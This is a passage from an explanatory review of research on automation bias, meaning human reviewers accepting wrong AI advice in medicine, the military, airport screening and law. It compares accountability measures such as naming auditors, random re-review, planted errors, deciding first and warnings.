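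A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested a chatbot instead. Its 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical sources as well as recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model less capable than newer ones. The researchers showed half of the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

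| Participants and measure | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (11), images rated correctly | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (11), images rated correctly | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (5), images rated correctly | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Doctors using ChatGPT (44), score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% (advice wrong in half of the cases) |
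| Doctors using ChatGPT (44), correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% (advice wrong in half of the cases) |

The doctors' scores understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the affected group's six recommendations were correct. After statistical adjustment, that group's reasoning score was 14 points lower across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of participants in both groups looked at ChatGPT's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

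The drop in the mammography experiment was larger, but every image came with a suggestion. The experiment therefore compared good advice with bad, and some of the gap may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below it. The suggestions in the mammography experiment were also wrong unusually often, and they did not come from a real AI system, as another review, *Augmentation or erosion*, notes.

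A later mammography study suggests that readers look less carefully when an AI reports nothing. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This resembles the weak form of automation bias, the form that accountability might reduce.

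All of these clinicians were used to answering for patients, and mock-juror studies suggest that they have reason to worry about liability. But in the experiments, the mammograms were several years old and the written cases were fictitious, so no patient could come to harm and nobody could sue. Neither experiment varied accountability. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. This is plausible, but the mammogram experiment provides no evidence for it.

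The doctors in the 2025 trial did face something like a request for reasons, because their scores depended partly on the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar, 2025), assessors who did not know which group a doctor belonged to would use a scoring guide designed to detect uncritical acceptance of errors. Wrong advice still lowered the scores. Since both groups had to give reasons, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without that requirement. It also can't show that the AI training was useless, because every doctor received it.

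Most randomised trials of this kind use written cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, doctors held spoken consultations with an AI that made suggestions while they were still gathering information. This trial also found signs of overreliance. Early advice may be especially hard to resist. The researcher Xu reports in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

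### Future officers and the public

Military officers also answer for their decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

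In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and performance during practice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and conclude that the cadets' advantage did not extend to accepting good advice. But this comparison may be flawed. If correct advice came up in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, they would have rejected it almost 90% of the time. More likely, the figures include trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how often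 either group dismissed useful advice.

The cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public, who would have scored about 50% by guessing. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice. The statistical adjustment partly accounts for this, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, while the cadets took part in 2025.

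Kahn and colleagues think military training and familiarity with AI may explain the difference. They add that cadets have an incentive to learn to use such systems well because they can expect to rely on them in combat. That is a kind of anticipated responsibility, but the survey did not measure it, and no cadet had to answer for a misidentified aircraft. The result is consistent with the idea that a sense of professional responsibility makes people more careful, but better training could explain it equally well.

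### Naming the auditor

Researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of personal accountability among auditors, because governments changed the accountability rules on known dates. An audit partner leads the team that examines a company's accounts, and so has to judge other people's work. Several governments have required audit firms to name this partner publicly, hoping that partners would be more careful with their own reputations at stake.

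In the United Kingdom, partners had to sign audit reports by name for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared companies' accounts before the rule with those from its first year. Audit quality can't be observed directly, so they used indirect signs. One was abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments that a company's business does not seem to explain and that may mean its managers are manipulating profits. These fell, and fewer companies reached an earnings threshold. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts, and audit fees rose.

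Other things may have changed in the same year, so Carcello and Li also compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. This approach is called difference-in-differences:

Estimated effect = change in companies under the new rule − change in comparison companies

The subtraction removes any fall in abnormal accruals that happened everywhere, for example because of the economy. After this adjustment, the results still generally favoured the British rule. But the method can't remove the effects of something that happened only in Britain at about the same time, which matters because the rule was introduced during a financial crisis.

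The United States instead required firms, from 31 January 2017, to name the partner in a separate document, Form AP, on the website of the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Partners continued to sign the audit report in the firm's name only. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found significantly better audit quality and higher fees in the first year.

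Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name*, began with the same kind of before-and-after comparison and also found improvements on several measures. They then added comparison groups. One was companies whose partners the public could already identify from records of shareholder meetings. The researchers searched the websites of 1,500 large companies and, for 2016, found 167 that named the partner. Another group was companies whose auditors had reported shortly before the rule took effect. A third was British companies, which had been naming partners for years.

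Most of the improvement then disappeared. Eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no significant change that the researchers could attribute to the rule. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner, relative to good news. With nine independent measures, at least one would appear significant by chance about 37% of the time, although this result appeared against both of the main comparison groups. Fees rose about 4% relative to those at companies that had already named their partners, but not significantly relative to the other groups. The data were precise enough to show that any effect on the eight measures without a significant change was probably smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

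Cunningham and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from the British ones. First, American partners may already have been about as accountable as a rule could make them, since they faced inspections by the regulator and a greater risk of lawsuits. This resembles the explanation for the pilots whom experimenters could not make measurably more careful. Second, being named on a form up to 35 days later may feel less personal than signing the report. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study that weakens this second explanation, because it found that audit quality did not change substantially in the Netherlands, where partners had to sign the report.

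The wider literature is just as divided. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* lists three studies that found significant improvements after rules required engagement partners to be named, and three that found little or no change.

Naming partners may also have made auditors more defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) finds that auditors issued more going-concern warnings, which express doubt that a company will stay in business, under the American rule, and that more of these warnings were false alarms. Auditors, like radiologists who order unnecessary follow-up scans, probably risk less blame for a false alarm than for a missed problem.

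These studies are only an indirect guide to AI review. Audit partners judge the work of colleagues they can question, and the studies measure features of companies' accounts rather than errors that a partner caught or missed. Most of the results also cover only a rule's first year in force.

### A comparison group for lawyers

The court cases show that personal answerability does not eliminate uncritical acceptance. Lawyers filed invented citations even though they had signed their names, faced an opponent with every reason to check, and could have looked up a citation in minutes. We don't know how many more they would have filed if nobody could punish them, so the 2,184 cases can't show whether answerability prevents most such errors or very few.

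Researchers could also apply the auditing method to court filings. Florida has changed its court rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Researchers could randomly sample filings from Florida and from a state without such a rule, before and after the change, and look up every citation. Unlike Charlotin's database, these samples would include filings without errors and errors that no judge noticed.

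If 1% of filings contained an invented citation and the rule halved that share in Florida, researchers would need about 11,000 filings from each state in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can do most of the checking for whether a decision exists. Checking whether the decision supports the lawyer's argument is slower because someone has to read it.

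## Which forms of accountability produce checking, and how other measures compare

Florida's new rule holds lawyers accountable for verifying their citations, not only for false ones that someone notices. Employers can similarly hold reviewers accountable for checking by recording which evidence they consulted, having someone else re-decide a random sample of their cases, or planting errors and scoring whether they catch them. Some evidence supports each method, but it comes mostly from research on attention and visual search, not from tests of accountability.

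### When a check is worth the effort

Suppose that checking an output costs a reviewer 1 unit of effort, and that missing an error costs her 100 units if anyone discovers it. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong and a fifth of missed errors come to light, then

Expected cost of skipping a check = 0.005 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.1

A check costs ten times as much as that, so a purely self-interested reviewer does not check. To change her mind through penalties alone, her employer would have to make a discovered miss cost more than 1,000 units. Most people have other reasons to check, such as professional pride, but the same sum can be used to compare what an employer might do:

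| What the employer does | Expected cost of skipping a check |
|---|---|
| Waits for errors to come to light | 0.1 |
| Re-reviews every output and penalises only missed errors | 0.5 |
| Re-reviews a random 2% and penalises any skipped check | about 2.1 |
| Plants errors in a further 2% of items and scores each one | about 2.1 |

Even if every error they miss is later found, reviewers have too little reason to check, because errors are so rare that skipping a check is nearly always harmless. The last two arrangements work because reviewers can be penalized for skipping a check even when the AI was right.

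These figures assume that a check always exposes an error, that every failure means a loss of 100 units, and that she has time to check. A reviewer who can fully check only 70 of her 400 daily outputs will miss most planted errors however much she fears them.

### Recording which evidence a reviewer consulted

A checking record starts with a list of the evidence that could expose an error in each kind of output. Software logs which items the reviewer opened and for how long, and the reviewer notes what they showed. A supervisor can later compare the notes with the evidence.

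A log of what a reviewer opened is not enough to show that she checked the automation's advice properly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. The students could test each diagnosis by clicking on readings, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened. In the first experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. A supervisor who saw only the log would have concluded that these 11 had done their job.

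In the second experiment, 88 students had to report what they had seen right after accepting or rejecting the aid's wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings, which a log would reveal. Another four had opened everything but could not report it correctly. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

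Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It falls between the weak and strong forms of automation bias, because the students opened the contrary evidence without taking it in. A reviewer should therefore have to write down what the evidence showed, and someone should check her answer against the document. She may misremember what she saw, as the pilots with phantom memories did.

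Some outputs have no fixed list of evidence to consult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, or saw evidence of a defect and misread it. A record of those checks would make the reviewer look diligent. It would be more useful if the reviewer also had to state, before running a test, which result would mean the output was wrong.

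None of these participants had to answer for their records, so the experiments can't show whether accountability would have made them more attentive or only made them click more.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

In a random re-review, a second person decides a random sample of finished cases from scratch, without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. The two then compare their answers, and the first reviewer explains what she checked. Tetlock's findings suggest that she should not know the second person's views. An employer would have to rotate the second reviewers, because a reviewer who gets comments from the same senior colleague for a year learns what that colleague thinks.

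Any sample of decisions used to hold reviewers accountable has to include outputs they accepted. In Catalonia's prison service, by contrast, a second person must approve any change an official makes to a rating from RisCanvi, a system that rates inmates' risk of reoffending, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The approval rule may not explain why officials agree so often, but it makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing, as does requiring a written reason only for overrides.

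Re-review also finds errors slowly. At 400 outputs a day, a 2% sample contains eight cases. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong and the first reviewer catches none of them, the second reviewer will find a missed error about once in 25 working days. On the other days, the only thing to discuss is how the first reviewer checked, so re-review depends on a good record of that checking.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include a similar arrangement in a framework for overseeing AI systems. In their radiology example, software records diagnoses for audit and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. They did not test whether this reduces errors, and they warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. The nearest experimental evidence is Schillemans's study of judges, who had no machine output to check.

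### Planting errors, as airports do

The idea of planting targets for people to find is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

Many airports use threat image projection, a system that merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags the item is told at once that the image was planted. The system also records the share of planted items each screener detects, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe as a way for airports to measure performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning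 to work. At the airport they studied, screeners detected 88% of the planted items.

A good score on planted items does not prove that planting helps people find real ones. The best evidence that it does comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. In the ordinary condition, one display in ten contained a T, and nobody told the students whether they were right. In the other condition, the researchers added 50 displays and told the students whether they had answered each one correctly. For about half of the students, all 50 added displays contained a T and were scattered among the rest. The other students saw the 50 in one block, and half of those displays contained a T.

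Students then found more of the real targets, whichever version they had. The effect was large (partial eta squared = 0.248), accounting for about 25% of the variation that the other factors in the experiment did not explain. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so the students had not simply started saying yes more often. They also searched longer before deciding that a display had no T (2.99 seconds, compared with 2.76).

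The experiment planted targets much more often than most employers could plant errors. The scattered version raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%, whereas planting errors in 2% of outputs would raise the error rate from 0.5% to 2.5%. The planted targets also looked exactly like the real ones. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind was planted. So a reviewer who keeps finding planted typing errors may get no better at noticing that the AI has ignored a document.

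The students also did not answer to anyone for their scores. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. They also cite an experiment in which video-recording people while they searched improved detection overall but left them just as prone to miss a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Planting targets may therefore help without any accountability. Researchers could test what accountability adds by comparing reviewers who see their scores privately with reviewers whose supervisors see them too.

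Employers can also use planted errors to learn things they could not otherwise know, such as when reviewers get tired. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes data from planted images showing that when workload was high, screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes and fell faster as the shift went on.

### What planted errors cost

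Reviewers can learn to recognise planted images. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of the images in which the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those in which it was inside a bag. A screener who looks for odd images could therefore score well and still miss a carefully packed weapon.

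Realistic errors may be even harder to invent for written work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all deletions of information. Nobody knows how closely planted errors like these resemble the errors in real papers. An employer could avoid part of this problem by reusing real AI errors found in earlier re-reviews.

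Planting also takes reviewers' time. If eight planted cases a day are added to the usual 400, checking them for six minutes each takes 48 minutes. Eight is still too few for a daily score, because a reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors on average would miss three or more on about one day in five by chance. After 20 days and 160 planted cases, the margin of error shrinks to about six percentage points either way.

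If only missed errors count against a reviewer, her easiest way to score well is to reject everything doubtful. The employer should therefore also include unusual-looking outputs that are known to be correct, and count overrides of these against her.

Resentment is harder to estimate. Reviewers may feel tricked, and Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability include an audience with a legitimate reason to ask. Announcing the scheme in advance and revealing each plant straight afterwards, as airports do, would probably help. A mild penalty would probably help too, but in the calculation above, the penalty for a missed plant has to exceed about 45 units to make checking worthwhile. If it were 20, the reviewer would lose only 0.5 units on average by skipping a check, and she would go back to skipping. The employer also has to restore the correct output before anyone acts on a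 planted one.

### Measures that do not rely on accountability

People who have seen an aid fail may check it even when no one holds them accountable. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all of them one at the end. Of those who had seen the early failure, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. Among the students who worked with the aid for longest, those who had seen it fail early also checked more of the necessary readings (97.4% against 92.0%). They kept doing so even as their trust in the aid recovered.

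These percentages represent two of 44 students and nine of 44, a gap that chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. Nearly all of the gap came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses before the final failure. In that subset, zero and six students followed the aid, compared with two and three among those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses. The benefit may therefore wear off, although the numbers are too small to be sure. Manzey and colleagues did not report whether an early failure also made students reject correct diagnoses.

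Another option is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen its assessment. When the AI was right, 35.1% of those who judged first got both cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen its assessment. The difference when the AI was right disappeared in a second experiment with 260 people.

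But people who form an independent judgement first may still abandon it after seeing the AI's. When those who judged first then saw the AI's mistaken assessment and could confirm or change it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. Few adopted the AI's answer outright, but many moved to "medium" probability of guilt. The larger experiment also found no significant difference between the groups at this stage.

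Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried showing the AI's answer less often. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, which they did in 26.5% of cases. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it, but they made slightly more errors when the AI was right.

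In another experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They rejected 41% of the correct advice they saw this way. Even so, the published results imply that when the AI was right, their final error rate was 4.3%, compared with 6.0% when they saw its answer from the start. When the AI was wrong, their error rate was 38%, compared with 28%. This was mainly because they made the same mistake as the AI in about a quarter of these cases, so nothing prompted them to look again.

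Warnings take the least effort of these measures, but their results are mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified invented tissue samples with an AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. In the first experiment, students told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of those samples, compared with 29% for students told nothing about its accuracy. The error rate was 20% for students told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors, though the effect was small (partial eta squared of 0.039). In the third, the general warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People who had no AI made errors on only 4% of the same samples.

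The warnings did not seem to make people ignore good advice. The third experiment included one kind of sample that people found fairly hard and the AI got right. Participants made errors on 13% of these samples without the AI, 3% with the AI, and 5% with both the AI and the warning.

A better display may not make reviewers more accurate either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface showed an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

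| Measure | Errors when the AI was wrong, without and with the measure | Effect when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Early failure of the aid (Manzey and colleagues) | 20.4% and 4.5% | Not reported |
| Deciding first (Agudo and colleagues, first experiment) | 65.8% and 56.8% after seeing the AI's answer; not significant | First judgements less accurate; no difference in the larger experiment |
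| AI's answer on request (Kokje and colleagues) | No significant difference | Slightly more errors |
| AI's answer only after disagreement (Kokje and colleagues) | 28% and 38% | Fewer errors (6.0% and 4.3%) |
| Warning that 20% of advice is wrong (Vicente and Matute) | 29% and 13% | Little change |
| General warning (Vicente and Matute) | About 30% and 17% in one experiment; 35% and 32%, not significant, in the next | Little change |

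The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the measures. The most encouraging results are for an early failure and a specific warning, both of which give people a reason to expect a mistake.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

None of the experiments in the table varied accountability. Kokje and colleagues promised participants in every condition a bonus for finishing in the top 10%. Kupfer and colleagues tested a warning and a statement of responsibility, but only on separate groups.

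Three earlier experiments came closer. Skitka told all her two-person crews that they were responsible for monitoring, so she could not tell whether the benefit of training depended on their being told this. Shah and Bliss found that accountability closed the gap between a poor aid and a better one, perhaps because a motive to check helps most when people already distrust the machine. But they did not vary people's experience of the aid failing separately from its reliability. Aghazadeh and colleagues combined pressure to justify an estimate with a stated accuracy rate, but did not test a stated error rate.

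Nobody seems to have combined deciding first with random re-review, although each could offset a weakness in the other. An auditor could compare the reviewer's first answer with her final one, and the reviewer would have to explain why she had abandoned a correct judgement. Deciding first might also reduce the blame she risks by disagreeing with the AI, as it did for radiologists in the mock-juror study.

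Agudo and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in which a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee settles any disagreement. But an auditor who looked only at disagreements would miss cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, which were about a quarter of the AI's errors in the face-matching experiment. To catch these, the auditor would also have to review some cases in which the person and the AI agreed.
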